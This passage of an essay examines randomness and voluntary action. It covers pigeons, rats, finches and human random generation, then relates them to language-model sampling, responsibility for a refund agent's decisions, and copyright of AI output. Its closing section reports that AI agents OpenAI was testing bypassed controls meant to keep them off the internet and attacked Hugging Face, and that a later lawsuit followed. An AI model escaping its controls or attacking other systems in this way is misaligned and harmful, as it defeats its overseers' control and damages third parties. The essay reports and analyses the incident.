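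$$\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{50} \approx 0.82$$

As the requirement rose, the pigeons' pecking became more varied and came close to that of a random generator.

The birds might have varied only because food arrived irregularly, which is known to make animals less consistent. To test this, Page and Neuringer gave each bird food on the same trials as before, whatever it pecked. The birds now tended to peck one key repeatedly. In another experiment, a bird had to vary its pecks when the keys were lit red and repeat one fixed sequence when they were lit blue. The pigeons learned to do this, and learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the colours.

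In a 1992 experiment, Neuringer let pigeons decide how much to vary their pecking. A computer classified each sequence of four pecks as a variation or a repetition, and Neuringer changed how often each kind earned food. The birds varied more when a larger share of their food came from varying.

Other animals can control the variability of their behaviour with some precision. Four groups of rats each had to meet a different standard of variability, and the groups with stricter standards behaved more variably. College students who earned points for drawing rectangles learned to keep the size, shape or position constant while varying the other two, although nobody had told them what earned the points.

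Barry Schwartz had earlier concluded that pigeons could not learn to vary. But his birds also had to peck each key exactly four times, and only 70 of the 256 possible sequences meet that condition. A bird that pecked at random would have failed almost three-quarters of the time, even though the procedure was meant to detect variable behaviour.

### Neuringer's account of voluntary action

Neuringer (2014), in *Operant Variability and the Evolution of Volition*, argues that unpredictability alone doesn't make an act voluntary. A radioactive atom emits particles unpredictably, but nobody thinks it decides when to emit them. Reward alone isn't enough either. Researchers can make a single brain cell fire more often by supplying dopamine whenever it fires, but few people would call the firing voluntary. In Neuringer's view, an action is voluntary when its consequences control both what the animal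 does and how predictably it does it.

He gives the example of a violinist. A beginner's notes vary widely only because the beginner can't control them. An accomplished player can repeat a passage almost exactly, or vary its loudness, pitch or tone on purpose.

Many animals behave unpredictably without this kind of control. A cockroach runs away from an approaching hand at an angle that nobody can predict, but the threat triggers the escape in any cockroach. The unpredictability is still useful, because a predator can exploit a predictable escape. Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, describes a snake that disturbs the water with one part of its body so that a fish, darting away by reflex, swims into the snake's mouth.

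The refund agent's predictability also changes with circumstances. It pays almost every time when the reasons for a refund are overwhelming, and it divides its cases between two steps when their scores are similar, because the sampler turns any close scores into a mixture. In Page and Neuringer's control experiment, pigeons stopped varying their behaviour when variation no longer earned them anything. The refund agent lacks this sensitivity to consequences and would go on varying whether or not this helped the shop or the customer.

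The guard trained with Arabi and colleagues' reward behaves more like the pigeons, because it learned to vary its inspections when doing so was rewarded. To meet Neuringer's standard, it would also have to stop varying them when this no longer helped.

That standard describes behaviour, so it leaves some of the philosophical questions open. The experimenter decided when variation would earn food, and a bird that follows the reward schedule perfectly might still have had no control over its motives. Neuringer also doesn't require a voluntary agent to understand its reasons or to answer for what it does. Pigeons can satisfy his account of voluntary behaviour, but Keshet's conditions for authorship are much more demanding.

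### Whether animals learn to vary or only learn what to peck next

A pigeon could meet the original requirement without any randomness, by going through six sequences in a fixed order. That would take a good memory, so researchers tried to interfere with memory in rats by making them wait up to 20 seconds between presses of two levers. Rats that had to repeat the sequence left, left, right, right did worse as the waits grew longer, but rats that had to vary their sequences did better. Rats given alcohol also did worse at repeating a sequence when one signal required it, but they varied as well as ever when another signal in the same session required variation.

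Neuringer takes this as evidence that animals have an internal source of randomness. He and Jensen acknowledge that no test can prove it, because a deterministic process such as computing the digits of π can also pass tests of randomness.

Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that rewarding variation increases it, but doubt that the animals learn to vary as such. They favour an explanation in which reward acts on many specific responses. If a pigeon gets food for left, left, right, left, that sequence becomes stronger and the bird repeats it. The repetition brings no food, so the sequence weakens again. Sequences that the bird hasn't used for a while are the most likely to be rewarded. This keeps all the sequences roughly in balance, so the bird looks unpredictable even though it hasn't learned to vary.

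Learned variation differs from most learned behaviour. Animals normally learn less well when the gap between an action and its reward is longer. But in one experiment, pigeons met the requirement to vary on about 75 per cent of trials when they had to wait two seconds after each peck, and on less than 32 per cent when they did not. As the reward approaches, ordinary learned behaviour also tends to become more accurate, while animals that have to vary become more repetitive.

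Another of their examples is weaker. Long sequences are usually harder to learn than short ones, but pigeons that had to peck a sequence different from their last three succeeded more often with eight pecks than with four. Random pecking would produce the same result, because there are many more possible sequences of eight pecks. A pigeon pecking at random would succeed with probability (15/16)³, or 0.82, with four pecks and (255/256)³, or 0.99, with eight.

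The best evidence for a general ability comes from rats tested in a new setting. An experimenter rewarded them for doing something different with a series of objects, such as touching a soup can, then rolling it. The rats later entered an unfamiliar room with food hidden in 30 objects they had never seen. They explored more of the objects and found more of the food than untrained rats did. A balance among old responses seems unlikely to explain that. However, many of the untrained rats stayed near the walls, which suggests they were frightened, so the training may have made the trained rats bolder rather than more inventive.

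The dispute is easier to settle for the trained guard, because we know the reward formula. The formula favours neglected servers, so it works much like the balancing process that Nergaard and Holth describe. But similar training also helped a model with distributions it had not practised. Balancing specific outcomes can apparently produce a more general skill, so the two explanations of the pigeons' behaviour may be less opposed than they seem.

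### Variation in birdsong

Songbirds have a brain circuit that adds variation to their song. A young zebra finch learns its song by listening to an adult and practising, and its early attempts vary widely. In 2005 Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee temporarily silenced an area called LMAN, the last stage of a circuit that the birds need for learning. The birds kept singing, but their songs immediately became much more repetitive. Much of the variation had therefore come from this circuit, not from imprecision in the muscles or in the pathway that produces the song.

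An adult male zebra finch sings more precisely to a female than when he is alone. Mimi Kao and Michael Brainard found that damage to the brain area LMAN makes the solitary song about as precise as the courtship song. Neuringer and Jensen cite research on other species in which males sang more varied and complex songs when females were present.

This kind of variation lets a bird improve its song. When Evren Tumer and Brainard played a burst of noise over a syllable whenever an adult Bengalese finch sang it above a certain pitch, the bird gradually sang it lower. It could do this because its pitch already varied slightly between renditions, so some escaped the noise. Sampling plays the same part in reinforcement learning, where a model has to produce varied outputs for some to earn more reward than others.

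LMAN acts somewhat like temperature in a language model, except that the bird's brain adjusts it to the social context. These findings don't show that a finch chooses to sing one note slightly flat. The brain controls how much the song varies, but the particular variation may be as arbitrary as a random draw of 0.60.

### How random people can be

People and language models are both poor at producing random sequences, but in different ways. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked people to name random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. In one task they were to name every height equally often, and in the other to name each height as often as it occurs in the population. Most participants produced noticeably different distributions in the two tasks, with more heights near the average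 in the second. GPT-4o, by contrast, had always given the likelier answer when asked to mix two answers.

People's mistakes were in the order of the heights. They repeated the previous height 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the same answers. With repeats removed, 22 per cent of moves went to a neighbouring height, compared with 7 per cent after shuffling. People also tended to keep going up or down for too long. Castillo and colleagues suggest that the mind generates each item by moving a short distance from the last one, usually in the same direction. They think the same process explains why people are inconsistent in tasks where consistency would serve them better.

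*Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) found that competition makes people more random. Students tried to produce random sequences of rock, paper and scissors, then played 200 rounds against a computer that looked for patterns in their moves, and then tried to produce random sequences again. The researchers measured randomness by how little a standard algorithm could compress each sequence, since repeated patterns make compression easier. The students' average score during the game, but not before or after it, fell within the range for sequences from an ordinary computer random-number generator. Telling students that they had to be random to win made no clear difference.

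The students were less random than the compression test suggested. They started with 100 points, gained one for each win and lost one for each defeat, so a truly random player would have finished with about 100 on average. Students who knew nothing about the computer's strategy averaged 76, and those who knew about it averaged 79. The program must have found patterns that the test missed.

With enough practice, people can respond more randomly. In an experiment by Neuringer, students who received detailed feedback over tens of thousands of responses learned to pass ten statistical tests of randomness. But being unpredictable takes effort, and people become more predictable when they have to attend to something else at the same time. The students in the rock-paper-scissors game became less predictable when an opponent was exploiting their habits. A language model's decoder, by contrast, produces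 random draws with almost no computation, whether or not they serve any purpose.

### Arbitrary and deliberate decisions in the brain

Neuroscientists who study voluntary action often ask people to do something for no reason, such as raising either hand. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, the participants are picking. Wong and colleagues explain that many researchers regard acting without a reason as the purest kind of free choice, although others have criticised this view.

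In Benjamin Libet's famous 1983 experiment, participants moved a finger whenever they felt like it and reported when they had first felt the urge. A slow electrical build-up in the brain, called the readiness potential, began several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does.

Frith argues that participants in such a task are in effect selecting a time interval at random. Brain scans show that the regions active when people choose freely between buttons are also active when they try to generate random sequences. In another experiment he describes, participants had to say whether a briefly shown picture was of a piano or a chair, though on some trials there was no picture. On those trials, researchers could predict the answer better than chance from brain activity before the trial began, and this activity reflected the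 person's earlier answers. When there was a picture, its effect overrode that of the earlier activity. A person with nothing to base a decision on may therefore rely on traces of previous decisions.

Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik compared picking and choosing directly in 2019. They showed participants pairs of charities and asked them to press a button for one. In the deliberate decisions, the charity they chose might receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In the arbitrary decisions, both might receive $500 whichever button they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary decisions but was absent, or at least much smaller, before the deliberate ones, even hard ones between charities that a participant liked about equally.

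Maoz and colleagues proposed a model to explain this. If nothing favours either button, random fluctuations in brain activity eventually push the decision process over a threshold, and averaging many such fluctuations produces what looks like a gradual build-up. If the charities' value to the person matters, that value mostly determines the choice and the fluctuations have less effect. The results fit the idea that noise influences a choice most when the person has little reason to prefer either option.

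This result supports the distinction between picking and choosing, but it doesn't settle whether chance plays a part in deliberate decisions. Scalp electrodes detect only some brain activity, and random events they miss could still affect which charity a person prefers. The experiment also didn't test whether the fluctuations were undetermined in the sense Kane requires.

It does suggest that arbitrary and deliberate decisions may differ more in people's brains than in the refund agent, because its sampler works the same way for both.

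### When randomness feels or looks free

When we feel that we chose an action, we are not directly perceiving what caused it. Frith describes patients with damage to the right side of the brain who insist that they can move a paralysed arm. They intend to move it, do not register the signal that it has not moved, and experience the movement as having happened. Randomness can also mislead people about choice.

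In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) had 249 students press P or Q 100 times, following a prompt each time. The prompts alternated for some students, while the computer selected them at random for the others. All the students then rated statements such as "I felt that I was freely choosing which keys to press" on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with random prompts felt that they had more choice, averaging 3.81 compared with 3.41, even though both groups were following orders. Before each key press, half the students in each group saw it described as their own thought ("I'll press P"). This made no difference to the effect, and neither did whether the students believed in free will.

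In a second experiment, 299 people watched videos of triangles and imagined that the triangles were aliens. Each triangle moved forward, turned left or right, and rested. One kind repeated the same series of nine actions seven times, while the other performed those actions in a newly shuffled order each time. Participants rated the random alien's behaviour as more freely chosen than the repetitive alien's (3.36 compared with 2.76). They also rated the random alien as more thoughtful, but not significantly more alive, intelligent or competent.

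Another 103 people watched a version in which the aliens could travel only on flat ground, shown as a white path on the screen. The path covered exactly the places that the alien would visit, so viewers could see from the start where it would go. They still thought the random alien had more choice:

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Fixed pattern | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice over own key presses | 3.41 | 3.81 |
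| Alien's choice, open ground | 2.76 | 3.36 |
| Alien's responsibility, open ground | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Alien's choice, restricted to the path | 2.67 | 3.26 |
| Alien's responsibility, restricted to the path | 3.00 | 3.03 |

People rated responsibility through two statements about whether the alien would be to blame if it harmed somebody. They held the random alien more responsible on open ground, but not on the path. People may stop linking randomness to blame once they can see an outside influence, or the path group may have been too small to show the effect. If its two halves were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference was roughly 0.4 points either way, so an effect as large as the one on open ground could have gone undetected.

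All the effects were modest. In the key-press experiment, a randomly chosen student who had random prompts would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen student from the other group only about 62% of the time. The ratings also averaged responses to two kinds of statement. Students with random prompts agreed significantly more that they could have pressed a different key. The difference was smaller for statements about having chosen freely, and it was not statistically significant in either half of the experiment alone. So the randomness mainly gave students the impression that things could have gone otherwise.

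It is also debatable whether the people who watched the aliens made a mistake. They could not have known that a program had shuffled the movements, and an animal that took a new route every time might well be choosing it. Even on the path, the alien could have been deciding which way to turn next. The key presses are stronger evidence of an error, because the students knew that a prompt specified each press.

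Ebert and Wegner think random behaviour looks free only when it makes sense in its context, as when a person takes one of two similarly attractive options. Sampling in a language model often meets this condition. For example, a model responding to a complaint about a damaged parcel could sensibly offer a refund or escalate the case. They also point out that adding "a random choice-making module" to a brain would not give it free will on most definitions. The phrase also fairly describes the sampler that engineers attach to a network.

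### Variation that fits the rewards

When people can see what an agent is trying to achieve, they seem to need more than randomness to judge its behaviour voluntary. In 2007 Neuringer, Jensen and Paul Piff showed participants a dot that moved repeatedly in one of three directions, each representing a gamble. The dot changed colour when it won. Participants judged how well its movements represented the voluntary choices of a human player.

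Computer programs controlled the dots. Each program gave option $i$ the probability

$$P_i = \frac{R_i^{\,s}}{\sum_j R_j^{\,s}}$$

where $R_i$ is the number of rewards that option had produced so far and $s$ is a fixed exponent. Suppose the three options had produced 50, 30 and 20 rewards. With $s = 1$, the program chose them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, exactly matching the rewards. With $s = 0.4$, the probabilities were 0.40, 0.33 and 0.28, so the dot was less predictable. With an exponent above 1, the program concentrated on the best option and became more predictable.

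Participants rated the program with $s = 1$ as most like a person choosing voluntarily. In another version, the researchers told participants that some dots showed real human players, and participants most often judged the same program to be human. Programs that were always highly unpredictable, or that nearly always took the best option, got lower ratings.

Neuringer and Jensen describe how the researchers then tested other explanations. To check whether people simply favoured the most successful program, they added one that always had the location of the next reward. It won far more often, but participants thought it looked less voluntary, apparently because its behaviour seemed controlled by something other than a gambler's uncertain choices. The researchers also added a program that matched the rewards in a fixed pattern, such as taking the first option five times, the second twice and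 the third once. It won exactly as often as the random matching program, but got lower ratings.

When participants in a further test couldn't see the rewards, they now judged the most unpredictable dot to be the most voluntary. They had no evidence about whether the behaviour served a purpose, so they relied on randomness alone. People using a chatbot may do something similar when they see its answers vary but can't see what in their request affected the probabilities, though nobody tested that here.

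The winning program closely resembles a language model's sampler. Since $R^s$ equals $\exp(s \ln R)$, the formula above is softmax with $\ln R$ as the score and $1/s$ as the temperature. Participants were therefore comparing samplers at different temperatures, and they judged temperature 1 the best imitation of voluntary choice. That program is a few lines of code that count rewards and draw a random number, and in the first version of the experiment participants knew that every dot was a program.

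Neuringer and Jensen raise an obvious objection to their own view, which is that people's agreement about what Santa Claus looks like would not show that he exists. They reply that their theory defines voluntary action by behaviour and does not look for a mental event behind it. Someone who accepts this definition should seriously consider whether the winning program acted voluntarily. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that choosing involves something besides well-adjusted randomness, such as wanting the rewards or understanding the options.

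### What people attribute to AI

People seem to judge whether an agent has free will mainly by whether they think it can choose. Brown University (2014) reported on experiments in which volunteers judged humans, a robot and other imaginary agents. The volunteers were most likely to say that an agent had free will and deserved blame if they thought it could make intentional choices and was free from the control of others. Their judgements hardly depended on whether they thought it had a soul. The robot was among the agents they blamed least.

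That was before chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a more recent survey described in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?*, two-thirds of people thought such tools had some degree of consciousness. But consciousness isn't the same as free will, and recent surveys about language models more often ask about abilities related to choice. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) attributed moderate agency to chatbots, on a measure that included pursuing goals, telling right from wrong and restraining impulses. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how far the AI systems they use can make plans and exercise self-control. Someone could rate both abilities highly without believing the system could have acted otherwise.

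The answers also depend on how the technology is described. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), less than five minutes of video changed the mental capacities people attributed to the models. A person's opinion of a chatbot may therefore reflect advertising as much as the chatbot's behaviour.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of sampling. To test it, researchers could show people the refund agent's decisions under greedy decoding and under sampling, ask how freely the agent chose, then explain that a random number produced the variation and ask again. If the sampled agent seemed freer only before the explanation, people would have been treating the variation as a sign of choice, not as choice itself.

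Some studies have asked people to judge imaginary machines. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, 300 people read descriptions of humanoids and judged whether the humanoids had free will, made choices and were morally responsible. The study aimed to explain why people associate indeterminism with consciousness. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, participants read about machines that looked, talked and acted just like humans. Some were told that the machines were conscious and others that they were not. Most attributed free will only to the conscious machines, which suggests that behaviour alone, random or not, would not have persuaded them.

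## Who is held responsible when an outcome is left to chance

If an AI agent refuses to refund a customer for a damaged parcel, the customer will want somebody to put the matter right, whether or not the agent has free will. People left decisions to chance long before they had computers, and they have fairly settled ways of deciding who is responsible for the result.

### Coins, lotteries and loaded guns

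If a flatmate tosses a coin to decide who does the washing-up, she is responsible for using a coin and for what heads and tails stood for. She doesn't have to explain why it landed heads, because she didn't choose that. But if she tosses a coin to decide whether to feed the baby, we blame her for tossing it, whichever way it lands.

In 2008 Oregon could afford public health insurance for about 10,000 more adults on low incomes. About 90,000 people signed up, so the state drew names at random. Officials had to answer for using a lottery instead of selecting people by medical need, for the rules on who could enter, and for running the draw honestly. But a woman who lost could not complain that officials had preferred her neighbour. Peter Stone, who distinguished picking from tossing a coin, thinks lotteries are useful because they keep bad reasons, such as favouritism, out of the decision.

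A person who gambles recklessly can still be held responsible when the outcome depends on chance. As part of a game, a 17-year-old named Malone held a revolver with one bullet in it against a 13-year-old friend and pulled the trigger three times. He did not expect it to fire, but the third pull killed the boy. Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld Malone's murder conviction in 1946 and put the chance that three pulls would fire the gun at at least 60 per cent.

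Malone did not choose which pull would be fatal, just as the flatmate did not choose heads, but he was still held responsible for the death because his game could kill a child and he had no good reason to take that risk. In Oregon's draw, any name was an acceptable winner, so the officials wronged nobody by accepting the result.

If the gun had not fired, Malone would have been just as reckless, but no court could have convicted him of murder. Philosophers disagree about whether he would also have deserved less blame, a problem Thomas Nagel discussed under the name of moral luck. Neither side thinks that someone whose gun does fire can excuse himself by blaming the odds.

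### Who set the odds for the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 complaints a year exactly like the one in the refund example. At temperature 1, the agent will refuse about 265 of these customers, give or take about 30 in most years. Nobody can predict which customers it will refuse. At temperature 0.5 it would refuse about 17, and at temperature 2 about 900. With top-p at 0.95 it would refuse none. So whoever controls these settings has a great deal of control over how many customers the agent refuses, but can't choose which ones.

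The developer and the shop both helped set that number. The developer trained the network that produces the scores, although nobody entered the 2.0 or the −1 by hand, and the shop influenced the scores through its instructions. For most leading models, the developer also sets the temperature. The shop decided which steps the agent could take, and could have left out "refuse" for customers with proof of damage. Its managers also decided to let the agent act without a human check.

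The shop has a weak excuse if it says it couldn't change the temperature, because it could have tested the agent, noticed the refusals and removed the option. The developer has a better excuse if it says it didn't know its model would handle parcels, since a temperature of 1 is harmless in other uses, such as writing a birthday poem. The shop therefore seems most responsible. The developer is responsible for what it told the shop about how much the model varies, and for scores that make a bad step more likely than it should be.

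The escalations are closer to Oregon's lottery, because sending the case to a human colleague is an acceptable response to a damaged parcel. But Oregon held a lottery because it had too few places, and the shop has no shortage of refunds. A customer who waits a week for her money while another with the same complaint gets it at once can fairly ask why a random number affected the decision. Sampling the wording of a reply is justified because the model writes better that way, but this hardly justifies sampling the decision to pay.

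In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot's error like wrong information on an ordinary page of the airline's website. The decision did not depend on whether the chatbot would have given the same answer with a different random seed.

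### Tracing the variation

Before anyone blames the draw for a refusal, they need to know that the draw produced it. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish six layers at which an agent's behaviour can vary between runs. Here they are with examples from the shop:

| Layer | What might differ between two runs | What would control or replay it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw selects "escalate" instead of "refund". | The same model, context, settings and generator state |
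| Computation and serving | Rounding reverses two options that are almost tied. | Often nothing the shop can do, if another company hosts the model |
| Context | The agent retrieves last year's refund policy. | A saved copy of the exact text that the model received |
| Parsing and orchestration | The program can't read the model's command, so it retries or hands the case to a human. | The same program version, rules and timing |
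| Tools and environment | The order database is down. | Recorded tool results |
| Business outcome | The customer waits, gives up and disputes the payment with her bank. | No seed. The shop has to follow and measure the whole process. |

A wrong refusal can start in any of the first five layers. If the agent retrieved an old policy, the person to ask is whoever maintains the policy documents, and the agent would have made the same mistake every time under greedy decoding. The differences in text between runs can be tiny. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a database query selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another.

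One recommendation is that businesses log the whole sequence: the context, the model's output, the command that the program extracted from it, the tool's result, any retries and the decisions of any safety checks. Another is that they check consequential actions before they take effect. If an agent refuses a refund, for example, a program would examine the refusal itself and not only the politeness of the message. A shop that keeps no such log can't tell the customer whether the refusal resulted from a random number or an out-of-date document. That is a separate failing, which results from the shop's decision about logs, whatever the agent did.

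### Reporting a distribution instead of an answer

With a log, the shop can explain one case after the fact. To know about the 265 refusals in advance, it has to run the same case many times. Researchers who use language models as instruments have begun to ask this of each other. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. They had models classify the sentiment of company filings and examined how variation in the labels affected the statistical results that depend on them. They warn about rounding and about unannounced updates by the provider, which can change the outputs even at temperature zero. They propose a standard for what researchers should report in their articles and replication files.

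Cui and Alexander (2026) reached a similar view by having language models carry out 480 data analyses, with ten runs of each configuration. The results varied considerably even under the same settings, so Cui and Alexander advise running a model several times independently and considering the whole spread. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that researchers state the exact model version, prompt, settings and date of access. It treats the work as replicated if a later team's results fall within margins fixed beforehand, such as two standard deviations of the original average.

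These proposals are for research and don't bind shops, but the shop could easily borrow the idea. If it runs the damaged-parcel case 100 times at temperature 1, it should expect about 53 immediate refunds, with a standard deviation of about 5. By the two-standard-deviation rule, anything from 43 to 63 would count as the same behaviour. If the shop repeats the test next month and gets 30, the behaviour has changed, perhaps because the developer has updated the model.

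A hundred runs would usually turn up two or three refusals as well, although about one test in fifteen would show none. A shop that has seen these refusals can no longer call the next one a freak accident. A shop that never ran the test has hardly any better excuse, since it could have run it in an afternoon. Hydari and Iqbal likewise advise businesses to measure success rates and kinds of failure over many runs wherever they expect variation.

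The customer, though, wants to know about her own parcel, and telling her that 97 people in a hundred fared better will not help. The shop owes her a correction, and it owes future customers a lower chance of the same error.

### Chance and the authorship of works

In copyright law, an author is the person who created a work and can therefore own rights in it. This is different from being responsible for an action, but U.S. officials have had to decide how a random process affects a person's claim to have made something. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025).

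Typing a prompt does not normally meet that standard. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* includes among the Office's reasons that models fill in whatever the prompt leaves open and produce different outputs from identical prompts. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a test in which the Office requested a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system supplied the cat's size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe and an unexplained human hand.

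Many users revise a prompt dozens of times before they are satisfied. The U.S. Copyright Office compared this to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The effort doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court decided in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

Some commenters pointed to Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint and could not control where every splash landed. The Copyright Office replied that he did control the colours, the layering and other artistic decisions, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected*. The Office reasoned the same way about photographs in which a wild animal happens to step into view, because the photographer still decided where to stand and how to expose the picture.

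That is a good answer, but it weakens one of the Office's reasons. If Pollock's work is his even though he could not have painted the same canvas twice, variation alone can't show that a user lacks control. A user who fixes the seed may get the same cat every time, including the hand, but she has determined no more of the picture than before. The gaps in her prompt are much better evidence that she lacks control, and they would exist even if the system used no random numbers. Keshet's case against language models also hardly depends on sampling.

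In the Copyright Office's view, a user who rejects 200 pictures and keeps one has only accepted the system's interpretation of her prompt. An article in the National Law Review objects that many artists work by accepting small accidents and making them part of the piece, and the user could say that she is doing the same. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author. Universal Music Group instead compared users to somebody who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song and then claims to have co-written it. That comparison fits a one-line prompt better than a page of instructions. The Office accepts that its conclusion could change if future tools give users more direct control, according to Mondaq's *The Copyright Office's Latest Guidance on AI and Copyrightability*.

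Selecting material can already count toward copyright protection. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office protected the human author's text and her arrangement of the material, but not the individual images, which an AI system had generated. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) describes that decision and the best-known court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the author of a picture, and the Office refused to register it. A trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court did so in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which leaves the refusal in place.

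Thaler had presented the picture as the machine's work alone, so the judges did not have to decide how much control a person who writes prompts needs to count as the author. Jason Allen raised that question in a 2024 Colorado suit over a picture for which he says he wrote at least 624 prompts.

The cat picture may therefore have no author in the legal sense, but someone can still be held responsible for it. If a user publishes a generated picture that defames her neighbour, it is no defence that she doesn't own the copyright.

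### The dispute over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people described the attack as the work of independent beings. The journalist Webb Wright reports in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told it as the story of three successive AI "civilizations", and that critics called his account fanciful. In contrast, The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) presented the attack as systems behaving exactly as people had designed them to.

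Neither description helps much in deciding who was at fault. Patel's emphasizes the agents over the company. The editorial's wording could suggest that OpenAI wanted the attack, but the company reported that its models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. A company can still be at fault for an outcome it didn't intend, as an engineer can be when a bridge collapses.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible. Like Malone, who did not know which pull would fire the gun, the shop can't predict which customer its agent will refuse next, but it can foresee that there will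 be one.

OpenAI had no exact odds to work from, so the state's case depends partly on earlier incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing and had told the public about only 27. If that is true, some further escape was easy to foresee. It is less obvious that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents working together to attack another company, and a court may have to decide how specific a developer's foresight needs to be.

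Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it helps the state argue foresight, since OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major lab has identified.

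The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC, and asks for court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and any profits from the alleged violations. It relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. A judge in such a case has to consider what the company did, knew and told people, but does not have to decide whether the agents chose to attack.

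A ruling against OpenAI would therefore be little evidence of whether the agents make choices. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, and nobody concludes that the employees have no free will. Owners also have to pay for damage done by their dogs, which may choose to bite, and factories for damage done by their boilers, which can't choose anything. Even if people could sue the agents themselves, that wouldn't prove the agents make choices, because a creditor can bring a claim against a ship under maritime law.

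Agency can affect liability when a person's free and deliberate act comes between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, because courts sometimes hold only that person responsible. For example, somebody who leaves a ladder in the garden is not usually liable for what a burglar does with it. A developer might similarly argue that its AI agent acted on its own. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, people and companies that develop, modify or use an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously, whether or not it really is autonomous. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.
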